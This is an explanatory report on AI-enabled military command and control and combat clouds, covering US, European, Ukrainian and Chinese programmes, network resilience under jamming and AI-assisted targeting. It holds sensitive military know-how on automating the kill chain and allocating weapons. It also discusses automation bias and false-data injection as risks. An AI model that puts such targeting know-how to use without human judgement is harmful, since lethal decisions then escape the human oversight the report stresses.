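# AI-enabled command and control and combat clouds: reliability, security and human oversight

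## What a combat cloud is and what AI does in it

A combat cloud is a military network in which aircraft, ships, vehicles and headquarters publish data to a shared pool and draw on it, instead of passing messages only along fixed links between units. The pool holds the positions of friendly and enemy forces, sensor readings, orders and the state of weapons. Newer versions add artificial intelligence (AI) software that picks objects out of video, sorts reports, and proposes targets or actions to a person who formally decides. Such software is a decision-support system, and the Pentagon's Maven Smart System is a well-known example. The term "combat cloud" comes from US Air Force circles of the early 2010s. Armies and allied air forces have since taken up the idea, and it underlies CJADC2 (Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control), the US concept for connecting all services and allies.

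### Command and control, and the links that carry it

Command and control (C2) is how commanders learn what is happening, decide, give orders and check that units carry them out. For a single target, this work follows a sequence that soldiers call the kill chain: find the target, identify it, track it, choose a weapon, strike, and assess the result. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, wrote in the Mitchell Institute's *Evolving Technologies and Warfare in the 21st Century* (2016) that this could take two months or more in the Second World War. One set of aircraft photographed the target, bombers attacked it, and another set went back to photograph the damage. He says the time had fallen to a few weeks by the Vietnam War and to minutes in recent wars, in which one aircraft could do the whole job. These are round numbers from an advocate of air power, and Deptula notes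 that nobody seriously contested American control of the air in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Much of the information travels over tactical data links, which are radio networks with fixed message formats. They carry orders, positions and tracks (a track is the system's running record of one object's estimated position, speed and identity). Link 16 is the common NATO example. Because the format is fixed, a receiving computer can display a track without anyone speaking or typing, but only if both ends use the same link, and the US services built several. In AFA's *21st Century Warfare* (2014), the transcript of an Air Force Association panel, General Mike Hostage described how this limited the F-22 fighter. Its computer combined its sensor readings into one estimate of what was out there, a process known as fusion, and passed the result to other F-22s. The pilot had to tell any other type of aircraft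 by voice over the radio.

Headquarters had the same trouble on a larger scale. Their staffs want a common operating picture, a shared map of friendly, enemy and civilian objects. Where systems do not connect, people keep the map current by listening, copying and retyping. *The Combat Cloud* (Hess, Kiser and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the US Air Force's staff college, describes two programs for planning air campaigns, one American and one NATO. They handled the daily mission schedule differently, so staff had to rework the message formats by hand to transfer it between them.

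Their most telling example comes from the last hours of the 1991 Gulf War. Ground commanders draw a fire support coordination line on the map, and pilots must clear any attack short of it with them. On 27 February the US Army moved the line north of the Euphrates so that its helicopters could attack roads north of Basra. The helicopters made only a few attacks, while idle strike aircraft lost the area in which they could have hit Iraqi forces escaping across the river. US Central Command corrected the line that evening. Hess and colleagues treat the episode as a failure to spread information and expect a shared picture to fix it. Their own account only partly supports this, because the two services had pushed the line back and forth to gain freedom for their own forces. A shared picture would have revealed that disagreement but not resolved it. Lieutenant General David McKiernan similarly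 said that friendly fire in Iraq in 2003 was a matter of unit discipline and using the right control measures, not of technology.

In the newer arrangement, a sensor or a soldier enters a fact once, the network stores it in a common form, and every authorised user's software reads it from there. Kenneth Alexander, an artillery operations sergeant major, says in the U.S. Army's *Two divisions team up to transform the Army* that data now goes "machine to machine", which he believes removes human error and frees soldiers to make decisions. This does remove typing errors, but it also removes the clerk who might have noticed that a grid reference made no sense.

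### Where the term came from

Hostage, then head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, used the phrase "combat cloud" in an interview with Deptula and another interviewer, which Second Line of Defense's *Shaping the Way Ahead for Airpower* (2013) dates to mid-December 2012. In the version published in Breaking Defense's *Why the Air Force Needs a Lot of F-35s* (2013), the cloud consists only of aircraft. F-22s and F-35s form the core, and older fighters extend the network and add weapons. As the headline suggests, Hostage was arguing for a large purchase of F-35s as well as explaining a new way to fight.

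Deptula soon extended the idea to land and sea forces in an interview with Laird (2014), published in *The Next Phase of Air Power*. He compared it with commercial cloud computing, except that the combat cloud would pool information from many sensors and weapons rather than computing power from many servers. Every platform would serve as both a sensor and a shooter, and would join the network as automatically as a mobile phone moves between cells. He wanted units to understand the commander's guidance well enough to carry on when part of the network dropped out, which he called graceful degradation. He also wanted humans to stay "in the technology loop", because more tools do not by themselves give better answers. Schanz (2014), in *The Combat Cloud*, an article in *Air Force Magazine*, reports that the combat cloud was also meant to ensure that no single point of attack could cripple American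 operations.

None of this was yet a specification. At the AFA panel that September, the former Air Force secretary Michael Wynne complained that the term "cries out for definition in an operational concept". Hostage defined it plainly as data that is always current, available anywhere in the battle area, and not held on one aircraft, so that all of it remains available when that aircraft leaves to refuel.

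In March 2016, Air Combat Command officially defined the combat cloud as "an overarching meshed network for data distribution and information sharing within ...", as quoted by Hess and colleagues. Each authorised user both contributes to the network and receives from it. The command also required the network to form and repair itself, degrade gracefully and have spare paths. Hess and colleagues illustrate these properties with a phone that drops from home Wi-Fi to 4G and then 3G, and recovers when it reaches the next Wi-Fi connection. They acknowledge that nobody is jamming the phone in this example.

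AI becomes part of the definition only later. Hess and colleagues mention algorithms that filter and sort, mostly for intelligence video. *Multi-Domain Combat Cloud* (Saur, 2021), an essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany, proposes a network of crewed and uncrewed platforms that humans operate and control with support from AI. The same software services would run at three levels: a cloud of a few large data centres, whose location hardly matters; a "fog" of mobile nodes, such as radar aircraft, with strong computers but less storage; and an edge made up of the sensors and weapons themselves. AI would manage the data and coordinate the nodes, chiefly to help people observe and make sense of a situation so that they could concentrate on deciding and acting. Saur, a retired German colonel, wrote the essay as an employee of Airbus, which sells military systems, and it includes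 no test results.

The term "combat cloud" has meant a fleet of aircraft (Hostage), a way of organising a whole force (Deptula), a data network (Air Combat Command) and a network with AI built in (Saur). The difference matters when someone claims that a combat cloud works, because the radios can pass a test even if the AI is unreliable, and jamming can stop an accurate AI model's output from reaching anyone.

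### Four layers

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which the Army is now fielding to its first divisions, is a concrete example of a combat cloud. *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, describes NGC2 as a stack of four layers. Each layer has its own programme manager, and the Army's budget request for fiscal year 2026 is also divided by layer.

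| Layer | What it does | Examples | Request, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Moves information between users | High-frequency radios, air-to-ground radios, jam-resistant satellite links | $1,742 million |
| Infrastructure | Stores data and runs software, with or without a connection to the central cloud | Computing hardware for vehicles, foot soldiers and command posts | $1,211 million |
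| Data | Gives all applications one common source | Analytic, AI and machine-learning services | $140 million |
| Applications | Gives users their tools | The common operating picture | $215 million |

Nearly nine-tenths of the money goes to radios and computers. The data layer, where GAO places the AI services, takes about four per cent. Everything the applications display comes out of the data layer, so its share of the cost understates its influence. The phrase "with or without a connection" in the second row means the system needs edge nodes, which are computers in vehicles or forward headquarters that keep working when they lose the central cloud. Where older equipment uses another message format, a gateway has to translate between the two formats.

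### One drone sighting, from camera to gun

Suppose a small drone films an armoured vehicle at the edge of a wood. The Army has demonstrated each of the following steps, but at different exercises in 2025 and 2026, so this example combines them.

The transport layer first provides a path for the video. At the Ivy Sting 2 exercise, a Ghost-X drone acted as a forward observer, traditionally a soldier who watches a target and calls for artillery. According to ASDNews's *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025), which reads like a supplier's account, the drone streamed live video over a network made by the defence company Anduril.

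A computer in the infrastructure layer then processes the video. Designers can send the whole video to a computer elsewhere, or put the computer on the aircraft and send only what it detects. Deptula argued for the second method in his interview with Laird because new sensors were producing more data than the links could carry. With this method, however, an officer who receives only the word "tank" and a grid reference has no footage to check.

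AI first acts in the data layer, where a model examines the images and labels the vehicle. Soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division had trained such models with staff from the software company Striveworks. According to ExecutiveGov, their commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, told reporters that once the software identifies an object as a tank, the identification "generates the fire mission", the request for artillery. He said that the AI did well on single targets and that the division would later test it on several at once.

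Other software then routes the report. At Ivy Mass, a division-sized exercise in May 2026, algorithms identified the type of data coming from a soldier's device and published it to both the artillery's common operating picture and the program that manages fire missions, as a sergeant explains in the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (2026). Ordinary rule-based code can do this kind of sorting and calculate how to aim a howitzer, so neither task requires AI.

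A person becomes involved at the application layer. In the sergeant's account, a fire support officer, who plans and coordinates artillery for the commander, uses the targeting information on the screen and sends the mission to the guns. This is the decision to fire, and it belongs to the officer and the commander above. By then the software has already labelled the object, placed it on the map and drafted the request. The officer starts from this proposal, whereas a predecessor might have started by listening to an observer's radio report and asking questions about it.

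The order then travels back down the stack. A photograph in Bailey's *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders’ readiness across the Pacific* (2026) shows howitzer crews in Hawaii in February 2026 rehearsing missions that reached them digitally through an NGC2 prototype. The same month, an Army howitzer fired on a target that the Marine Corps had supplied, using Marine data, according to Breaking Defense's *Army and Marine Corps successfully shared fire mission data at recent exercise* (2026). After the shells land, AI can also help assess the damage. The drone at Ivy Sting 2 also fed automated damage assessment, which helps someone judge whether to fire again. If the model had mistaken a tractor for a tank at the start, it might repeat the error and report a destroyed tank.

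The chain had gaps at Ivy Sting 3, where the new artillery program could not yet calculate every kind of mission the division needed (The Washington Times, 2025). Army testers who evaluated an exercise in January and February 2026 found the transport layer resilient but, in GAO's summary, not "stressed to the fullest capacity". They left it to later events to test how the data layer and the cloud behave when communications are denied, degraded, intermittent or limited (DDIL), as armies expect under jamming and attack.

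### The case for building one, and the worries

Supporters cite speed as the main benefit. Major Walt Ange of the 4th Infantry Division told The Washington Times that his unit had gone "from minutes to, right now, seconds". That is a participant's impression from an exercise, but there is old evidence that minutes matter. Hess and colleagues cite a 1970 Air Force report on small battles in Vietnam, where fighter-bombers took an average of 39.3 minutes to answer a call for help, longer than the average battle of 32.3 minutes. Armed observation planes cut the response to 8.1 minutes, and friendly troops then won more often and lost fewer people. However, the gain came from having a different aircraft on hand, not from a faster network. A combat cloud can speed up the request for help but can't reduce the distance the aircraft has to fly.

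The second argument is economy. If machines pass data to one another, fewer soldiers need to copy it. Deptula goes further, arguing that a connected force might achieve more over a larger area with fewer aircraft and other systems. In the Mitchell Institute paper, he makes this conditional on links that resist jamming and intrusion. This condition matters a great deal because a smaller force that relies on its network has less to fall back on if the network fails.

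AI can also search through surveillance video that nobody has time to watch. Hess and colleagues write that Air Force units produced about 1,600 hours of video a day in 2014 and that handling it takes upwards of 100,000 people. The second figure must cover far more than watching, because one viewer per screen would fill only 200 eight-hour shifts a day. Most surveillance video shows nothing of interest, and using software to find the few minutes worth a person's attention is probably the least controversial use of AI in the system.

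These benefits come with concerns about reliability, security and human oversight. Links fail under jamming, models mislabel objects, and a mistake in the shared picture reaches everyone who uses it. On security, Saur warns of attackers who inject false data or malicious software. Hess and colleagues fear that a user with access to one part of the cloud could reach all of it, which makes a stolen password or a disloyal ally far more dangerous than on separate networks. Human oversight can be too light or too heavy. Officers with seconds to decide may accept whatever the software proposes, a tendency called automation bias. Senior commanders who can suddenly see everything may take over small decisions from the people on the spot, who then stop acting without permission. Hess and colleagues call this permission "drunkenness" and thought the Air Force already had the habit.

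## The main programmes and how far they have got

By late 2026 no country had finished a combat cloud for all its forces. The Pentagon has a concept and many separate projects, and the US Army is equipping its first divisions. France and Germany have cancelled the fighter at the centre of their joint system but say they will keep its cloud. Ukraine uses a simpler system every day.

### CJADC2, a concept without a programme

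The Pentagon set out Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) in 2019 and assigned a team to oversee it in 2020. In 2023 it extended the concept to allies and renamed it Combined JADC2 (CJADC2). CJADC2 would replace the retyping of data from one system into another, which GAO's April 2025 audit, *Defense Command and Control*, calls "swivel chair" analysis. Staff retype data partly because the systems use different formats and partly because some of the data is more highly classified than the rest, so better software alone won't end the practice.

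The Pentagon first promised to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", a goal that a senior Air Force official told GAO is now largely regarded as unrealistic and unhelpful. The goal that replaced it is vaguer. In briefings between 2020 and 2024, the team in charge called CJADC2 a warfighting function and an "art and science of decision-making", and said it was not an acquisition programme and had no single end state. This is defensible, since armed forces never finish improving how they command, but it also means that CJADC2 has no overall deadline or budget to be measured against.

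In October 2024 the team listed 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform. They include tracking a target continuously across domains, generating courses of action and selecting the best, distributing rules of engagement, and sharing data with allies. Officials in the services welcomed the list as general guidance, but it did not specify what to buy first or how to measure progress.

The Pentagon asked for over $1.4 billion for CJADC2 activities in fiscal year 2025, spread across many organisations. The Air Force has its Advanced Battle Management System, the Army has Project Convergence and the Navy has Project Overmatch. The regional commands that would fight a war have their own projects, such as Indo-Pacific Command's Joint Fires Network for planning strikes and Northern Command's AI-based decision-support system. GAO's auditors spoke to all 11 combatant commands, and officials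 at several could not explain how their work contributed to CJADC2. GAO concluded that without clearer direction these organisations would continue to work "largely in isolation", and that the Pentagon might reach its goal much more slowly, if at all.

Some of the separate projects have produced results. The Pentagon's digital and AI office runs an experiment about every three months, using live data on operational networks. US Central Command said tools from one of these experiments let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in support of one operation, and its officials believe AI could raise this to 5,000. These figures come from the users themselves and don't measure how many of the targets were correct. At 5,000 a day, one person approving every target around the clock would have about 17 seconds for each.

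GAO recommended that the Pentagon set up a framework for guiding investment and tracking progress, share the lessons of experiments, and deal with the main obstacles. The Pentagon accepted the last two recommendations and partly accepted the first, replying that its existing process for managing groups of programmes would give the Secretary of Defense the necessary information. GAO agreed that this could work but noted that the Pentagon had not yet fully applied the process to CJADC2. Dealing with the obstacles may prove harder than setting up the framework. Officials blamed secrecy rules for some of the longest delays in sharing data, and CJADC2's leaders told the auditors that such problems were outside their remit.

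### The Army's network: two prototypes and one data layer

The Army's four-layer network, NGC2, is more tangible. It follows C2 Fix, a quicker upgrade that drew on lessons from the war in Ukraine and that Army officials describe as a "down payment". C2 Fix gave three divisions and one other brigade mostly commercial equipment, including satellite antennas, handheld devices and aerials that drones lift to extend radio range. Based on trials, the Army recommended strengthening and waterproofing the commercial kits for mud, mountains and dense forest.

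By August 2025 the Army had signed agreements for two NGC2 software prototypes. The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado received Anduril's prototype with the full set of new hardware, while the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii ran Lockheed Martin's on C2 Fix equipment. The Army rated both as low technical risk, although an internal Army memo that September sharply criticised the security of an early version of Anduril's prototype.

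After about ten months of trials, the Army settled on one common data layer. Anduril is in charge of it, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), an announcement of 22 June. Anduril's Lattice software and Palantir's Foundry will carry data between front-line computers and the central cloud. Raft will supply registries of the available data, along with tools for converting it. Lockheed Martin remains the lead contractor for the 25th Division's whole system. Both divisions can still tailor their applications and hardware.

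The choice makes sense, because two incompatible data layers would have recreated within the Army the problem NGC2 is meant to solve. But Army officials told GAO that using several vendors encourages innovation and lets the service revisit its choices. This becomes harder once every application depends on one data layer.

The cost of the whole system is unknown. The often-quoted figure of $3.3 billion is the Army's request for fiscal year 2026 alone, about $1.2 billion more than for the same budget lines a year earlier. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division costs over $1 billion, including hardware, software and licences. At that price, eleven divisions would cost more than $11 billion, excluding corps headquarters and the upkeep of delivered systems. That total is only a rough guide, because an airborne division should cost less than an armoured one. Officials expect to need several billion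 dollars a year.

The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, in September 2032. Its detailed plans run only to the end of fiscal 2027, by which time it intends to have added I Corps and the 7th Infantry Division and returned to the 25th. Its spending estimate assumes two units a year. If it kept to that pace from fiscal 2028, it would have equipped 14 of the 15 units by the deadline, which is close to the goal but leaves no room for delay or a budget cut.

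In August 2026 GAO recommended a fielding schedule that lists the units to be equipped each year and an estimate of the system's lifetime cost, with a first version in the fiscal 2028 budget request. The Pentagon agreed to both. Army officials had preferred to wait for the results of the two divisional trials before estimating long-term costs. But the Army has moved beyond experimenting and already planned a 30-month effort to replace older radios and computers, so it risks retiring equipment before it knows whether it can afford the new system for everyone.

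### Europe keeps the cloud and drops the fighter

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) began in 2017 as a Franco-German project, and Spain joined in 2019. It would have combined a new fighter, drones flying alongside it and a combat cloud connecting them. In *The Restructuring of FCAS*, a policy brief for the German Council on Foreign Relations, Archambault (2026) describes the cloud as an open system for communication and information-sharing. A pilot could, for example, use what a drone further ahead had detected. Airbus in Germany led the work on the cloud, with Thales in France and Indra in Spain.

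The companies developing the combat cloud seem to have worked together well. Each controlled its own share of the work, which reduced disputes, though several of Archambault's interviewees thought this might also limit technical progress. Dassault and Airbus, by contrast, fought over who would lead work on the fighter, and their governments never settled what the aircraft was for. France needed it to carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, while Germany needed neither capability. In June 2026 the two governments gave up on the joint fighter.

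The cloud had also stalled by then, because the partners had organised FCAS so that all seven parts had to move together from study to technology development to demonstration. When the fighter could not enter the demonstration phase, the companies building the cloud could not get contracts for that phase either.

Both governments nevertheless promised to save the cloud. Reuters' *Germany's Merz says new Franco-German air defence data project to be outlined* (2026) reported on 10 June that their defence ministers would work out a new project by July. In a declaration on 17 July, France and Germany said they would define a "European collaborative combat standard" for all European air systems (Bundesregierung, 2026). Il Foglio's *Macron and Merz are giving it another go* (2026) describes the plan as an open, modular architecture for connecting fighters, drones and weapons. President Macron said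 cooperation was continuing on everything except the joint aircraft and its engines (Boursorama, *Berlin et Paris resserrent les rangs après l'échec du Scaf*, 2026).

"Continuing" overstates this work, because governments can agree on a standard, which is a set of rules for exchanging data, without paying anyone to build a network. The contracts that paid for development are running out. In June, Sprenger (2026) reported in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* that the existing FCAS contracts would end during the year. Archambault includes the cloud among the parts whose contracts had expired or soon would, and calls talk of continuing parts of the programme "illusory" because any further work would need new objectives and possibly new teams. France still plans about €570 million in FCAS payments for 2027, according to BuzzArena's *SCAF et Eurodrone*,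 but much of that will support a French fighter.

Officials continued to express support for the cloud in the autumn, but Germany did not decide on its next aircraft. General Jérôme Bellanger, the head of the French air force, told a parliamentary committee in October that France would develop its own fighter to fly conventional missions by 2040. He added that France must "absolutely continue" working on the cloud with Germany and other countries (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse*). He and his German counterpart both want common operational requirements for it, which suggests that they do not yet have them. Defence minister Boris Pistorius said on 9 November that Germany would decide how to proceed on a fighter in the first quarter of 2027 (UA.News, *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes*). Three weeks later, Chancellor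 Merz named the British-Italian-Japanese Global Combat Air Programme, a fighter project, as one of two alternatives (Yeni Şafak, 2026, *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program*).

With several aircraft in prospect, some analysts think the cloud is the part most worth sharing. *After FCAS* (2026), a policy brief by Björn Fägersten for the Brussels research centre CSDS, proposes a modular approach in which countries keep their own fighters but share technologies such as engines or a digital cloud. It suggests that a common "digital backbone" connecting different aircraft, sensors and weapons could be Europe's biggest strategic opportunity. A shared backbone would also suit existing fleets, since Germany will fly American F-35s alongside its Eurofighters whatever it decides next year.

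Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it's dead* (2026) accepts that separate aircraft with a shared cloud might work, but expects the partners to lose much of the saving that cooperation promised. Archambault notes that early work on the cloud needed only general information about the fighter, whereas building demonstrators required much closer integration with it. If several aircraft shared a cloud, engineers would have to repeat that integration for each one's computers, antennas and security rules. Fägersten's proposal is still the most sensible use of what FCAS leaves behind, but it justifies starting new development and does not show that the old cloud is nearly ready.

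### Ukraine, Britain, NATO and China

Ukraine's Delta began as a small tool built by volunteers from the drone group Aerorozvidka after Russia's first invasion in 2014, and the defence ministry later took it over. Its core is a digital map on which soldiers combine drone footage, satellite images and reports from the ground, using an ordinary computer, tablet or phone. Developers have since added live drone video and tools for planning drone missions. In February 2023 the Ukrainian government formally adopted Delta for its forces and allowed it to be hosted on cloud servers abroad. Hosting it abroad keeps the servers out of reach of Russian missiles but makes users depend on a connection out of the country.

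Britain's plans are newer. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, so that a sensor in one service could pass a target to a weapon in another, and the government promised more than £1 billion for it. In March 2025 NATO's communications agency bought a version of an existing product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NATO said the purchase took only six months. The system gives the alliance's staff a common tool but does not by itself connect members' networks.

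In a European Union project called LATACC2, land units from eight countries, including France, Germany and Sweden, exchanged radar and camera data, their own positions and the locations of minefields at a former air base near Paris in November 2026. UA.News' *EU to provide €45m for second phase of LATACC2 project* reports that a second phase began on 1 December and will run until November 2030. The participants want to move from detecting threats together to coordinating combat, and to add helicopters and soldiers on foot. With €45 million in EU funds over four years, this phase is small compared with NGC2.

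China publishes more about its ideas than about its systems. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare", in which AI plays a central part, as "on the horizon". The Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power describes a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which Chinese forces would use a command network with big data and AI to find weak points in an opponent's system of forces, then strike them from several domains at once. The opponent's combat cloud would be an obvious target.

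Chinese specialists are less confident than this suggests. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found authors worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI that commanders could not trust. American auditors and officers share many of these worries. Journal articles show what officers and engineers are debating, but not what the Chinese military has put into service.

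### Central and federated designs

A central design keeps data in one store, or at least under one set of software and rules. A federated design leaves data with the organisations that own it and connects their systems through agreed interfaces. Delta is close to the central model. NGC2 is moving towards common rules inside one army, although its edge nodes also hold data.

The Pentagon as a whole has moved towards federation. In 2023 its digital and AI office began work on a software layer to integrate data from across the department. After a change of leadership, officials described the same project as a way to connect data that stays in existing systems, and told GAO that the department would have no single data repository or integration layer for all its data.

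Central control tells users where to look, lets an AI model draw on all the data at once, and makes one organisation responsible for correcting mistakes. But it requires an authority that everyone obeys. An army has that authority over its divisions, but the Pentagon has little of it over its services, and no ally has it over another. A central system can also tie its users to one supplier. Officials from several organisations told GAO they feared this after seeing how heavily the Pentagon's experiments relied on one contractor's AI software.

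Federation suits allies because each country keeps control of its data and can withdraw without bringing down the network. But engineers have to maintain every interface as the systems on both sides change, and two countries may hold different records of the same tank. Calling separate systems a federation can also disguise a failure to integrate them. The American services described by GAO already keep their own data and run their own projects, but they lack the agreed interfaces that would make them a federation.

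The FCAS partners planned the combat cloud as part of one tightly coupled system, although none of them could overrule the others when the fighter ran into trouble. Under the standard that France and Germany promised in July 2026, each country could build its own cloud at its own pace, provided the clouds can exchange data. A dispute over one aircraft would then no longer stop work on the rest.

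## Links and computers: working when connections fail

An army's data has to travel by radio, satellite or cable, whether it is kept in one store or with the units that own it, and an enemy will try to stop it. Under jamming and attack (DDIL conditions), a link may work for ten minutes, become very slow and then fail. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a unit can still do on its own, and which computers and records it needs for that.

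### Three jobs with different needs

The value of a link depends on its delay, its bandwidth (how much data it carries per second) and its assurance (how sure users can be that a message gets through). Low delay and high bandwidth together take more electrical power than most front-line units can spare. Watling (2023) therefore proposes three networks that exchange data, instead of one network for everything, in *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. He rates each network's needs as follows.

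| Job | Delay it can tolerate | Bandwidth | Assurance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters planning | High | High | Low | Long |
| Fire control | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Tracking and coordinating nearby units | Medium | Low | Medium | Short |

A plan for tomorrow's operation may include maps and imagery, and a half-hour delay in receiving it does little harm. Watling points out that deciding faster does not shorten the time a unit takes to drive from one place to another, so what matters is giving the order at the right moment. Fire control needs much fresher data. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds, so a position that old is of little use to an air-defence crew. Units sharing their positions with neighbours send short, frequent messages over a few kilometres.

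These are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, about a design he calls a "straw man". The summary on RUSI's web page for the paper differs from the table. It lists high bandwidth for fire control, only medium bandwidth for planning, and high assurance for unit tracking. Both versions agree on delay, which is the sounder part of the scheme.

Watling also uses "combat cloud" more narrowly than the Americans do. He means only the planning network, a store of data that staff and commanders reach by satellite when it suits them, and he would keep fire control out of it. The US Army's NGC2, by contrast, sends fire missions through the same stack as everything else.

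### Mesh radios and satellites

On a traditional company radio net, everyone listens to one frequency and one person speaks at a time. A central hub, like a Wi-Fi router, can carry far more data, but if the hub fails, the whole network does too. In a mobile ad hoc network, or mesh, every radio is also a router. It breaks messages into small packets and passes them through whichever neighbours it can reach. If a hill blocks the path between two vehicles, a third vehicle on the ridge relays the packets, and if that vehicle is destroyed, the packets take another route. Watling adds that a mesh's transmissions are harder for an enemy to interpret, because many radios transmit small amounts and none stands out as the command post.

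A mesh network drains soldiers' batteries faster because each radio forwards other people's traffic even when its own user has nothing to send. Routing also becomes more complicated and fragile as the mesh grows. Watling concludes that a mesh suits a company and its attachments but can't connect a whole army. He also proposes reconfirming users' credentials at set intervals rather than each time a radio drops out, so that a patrol that goes silent to hide doesn't have to ask for readmission every time it switches back on.

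Data has to leave the mesh by another link to reach a distant headquarters. In one of Watling's examples, a British Wildcat helicopter flies into a company's area, joins its mesh and receives a report of enemy forces on the company's flank. The helicopter passes the report over Link 16, through other aircraft, to the headquarters that controls artillery. Without a helicopter, a vehicle might send the same report by a beam of light to a relay drone, by high-frequency radio or by satellite. Watling calls this a "kill web" because the report takes the fastest route open at that moment instead of a fixed chain.

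Satellites cover the long distances. Older communications satellites sit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and come down. SpaceX's Starlink satellites fly at around 550 kilometres, which cuts that part of the delay to a few thousandths of a second, and there are so many of them that losing one hardly matters. But every terminal needs electrical power, a clear view of the sky and SpaceX's software on the ground.

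### When capacity falls

The simplest way to cope with a weak link is to send less. A report of a sighting needs only a grid reference, a type of object and a time. If the report takes 100 bytes and a video stream runs at two megabits a second, one second of video uses as much capacity as 2,500 reports. This saving is the main reason to process video on the drone.

The remaining data has to queue. Watling wants the network's software to rank it by priority, with live aircraft tracks near the top because they go out of date within seconds, while routine reports wait for spare capacity. He describes a convoy of four supply trucks that checks in by satellite at an agreed time, downloads its orders and a route, and closes the link. After the trucks deliver their load, the crew's report travels over the local mesh and waits there until a satellite connection is available. The convoy doesn't need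 a constant connection for this job, and it is harder to find without one.

The weakness is that staff have to set the order of priority before the battle. If the enemy brings a weapon that isn't on the list, reports about it may wait behind routine traffic. Soldiers therefore need a way to move a message to the front by hand, and the discipline not to do it for every message.

Watling doubts that an enemy could jam all communications over a wide area for long, because powerful jammers reveal their own position and invite attack. He expects patchy interruptions instead, made worse by friendly units that turn off their radios to avoid detection. A commander may then trust a map that has stopped updating without warning. Watling therefore wants the system to measure its own delays and warn users when some information is no longer reaching them. The screen should distinguish a friendly platoon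 that last reported forty minutes ago from one that reported forty seconds ago, and adding this feature would cost less than building a jam-proof radio.

### What a second link adds

Suppose a radio link and a satellite link each work 80 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both are down for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time, and at least one works for the other 96 per cent. A unit with both links would average just under one hour a day without contact, compared with nearly five hours with only one link. In general, if *n* links fail independently and each works with probability *p*, the probability that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A third link of the same quality would therefore raise availability to 99.2 per cent.

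Independence means that the failure of one link makes the failure of the other no more likely. The links are not independent if the same jammer can disrupt both, or if they share a generator or a piece of software. If they always fail together, availability stays at 80 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the links are equally capable, which is seldom true. If the backup can carry text but no video, users have only text for 16 per cent of the time.

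When a message has to cross several links in a row, each extra link instead lowers its chance of getting through immediately. A report that must travel over a mesh network and then a satellite link, each available 80 per cent of the time, gets through immediately only 64 per cent of the time, again assuming the links fail independently. The basic case for edge nodes is that they put the computer next to the soldier, so data has fewer links to cross.

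### The last interceptor

Moving the computers forward creates a new difficulty, because several of them now hold copies of the same record. For example, two air-defence command posts, North and South, might share a launcher with one interceptor left. Each post's record reads "interceptors available: 1", and each has the authority to assign that interceptor. Jamming then cuts the link between the posts. The launcher can receive orders from both but keeps its transmitter off so that the enemy can't find it.

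An aircraft approaches South, whose record shows the interceptor as unused. With the link down, South can't tell whether North has already used it. South can wait for the link to return, but the aircraft may get through while a good interceptor is still on the launcher. Or it can assign the interceptor now and risk that North has done the same. The launcher will fire only once, so South's commander might count on a missile that has already gone and not call for a fighter or send people to shelter.

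Computer scientists know this as the CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002. The letters stand for three properties:

- *Consistency*: anyone who reads a record gets its latest value, as if only one copy existed.
- *Availability*: every working computer that receives a request eventually answers it.
- *Partition tolerance*: the system keeps its guarantees even when the network loses any number of messages between computers.

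No system can guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of network splits all at once. Gilbert and Lynch's argument closely resembles South's predicament. Someone changes a record on one computer, the network loses every message about the change, and someone else requests the value from a second computer. The second computer can give the old value, which breaks consistency, or give no answer, which breaks availability. Designers have to choose between the two only while the network is split. The popular summary, "pick two of three", is misleading because it implies that designers can also choose whether the network splits, and in war the enemy can split it.

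A combat cloud can also handle different records differently when connections fail. An old position for a friendly truck is usually better than a blank map, so the map should stay available. Records of scarce weapons need more care, which armies can provide in a few ways.

One option is local authority. For example, a rule might let North alone decide if it loses contact with South. This prevents double assignment, but South can't use the interceptor even if South is the only post under attack. Watling accepts some delegation, such as a headquarters approving fire missions in advance between a battalion and the guns assigned to support it, but he doesn't want this to be the normal route. Front-line units have fewer sensors to compare, so they raise more false alarms about things beyond their view. They may use scarce munitions on their own problem while a worse one is developing elsewhere,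 and the headquarters learns less about the battle. These are good reasons for central control while the link works, but they carry much less weight once it fails, because the headquarters can no longer compare sensor data for units that can't reach it.

Authority could pass to the local unit after a set period of silence. If that period is too short, a late message could leave two posts in charge at once, but a longer wait may let an aircraft pass before the local unit has authority to act.

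Commanders can instead divide the stock beforehand. With ten interceptors, North and South might each get five, which they can use without asking each other. But suppose eight aircraft attack North and two attack South, and each interceptor destroys one. North runs out with three aircraft still coming, while South has three interceptors it can't release. If there is only one interceptor, commanders have to assign it to one post in the plan so that the other can prepare to do without it.

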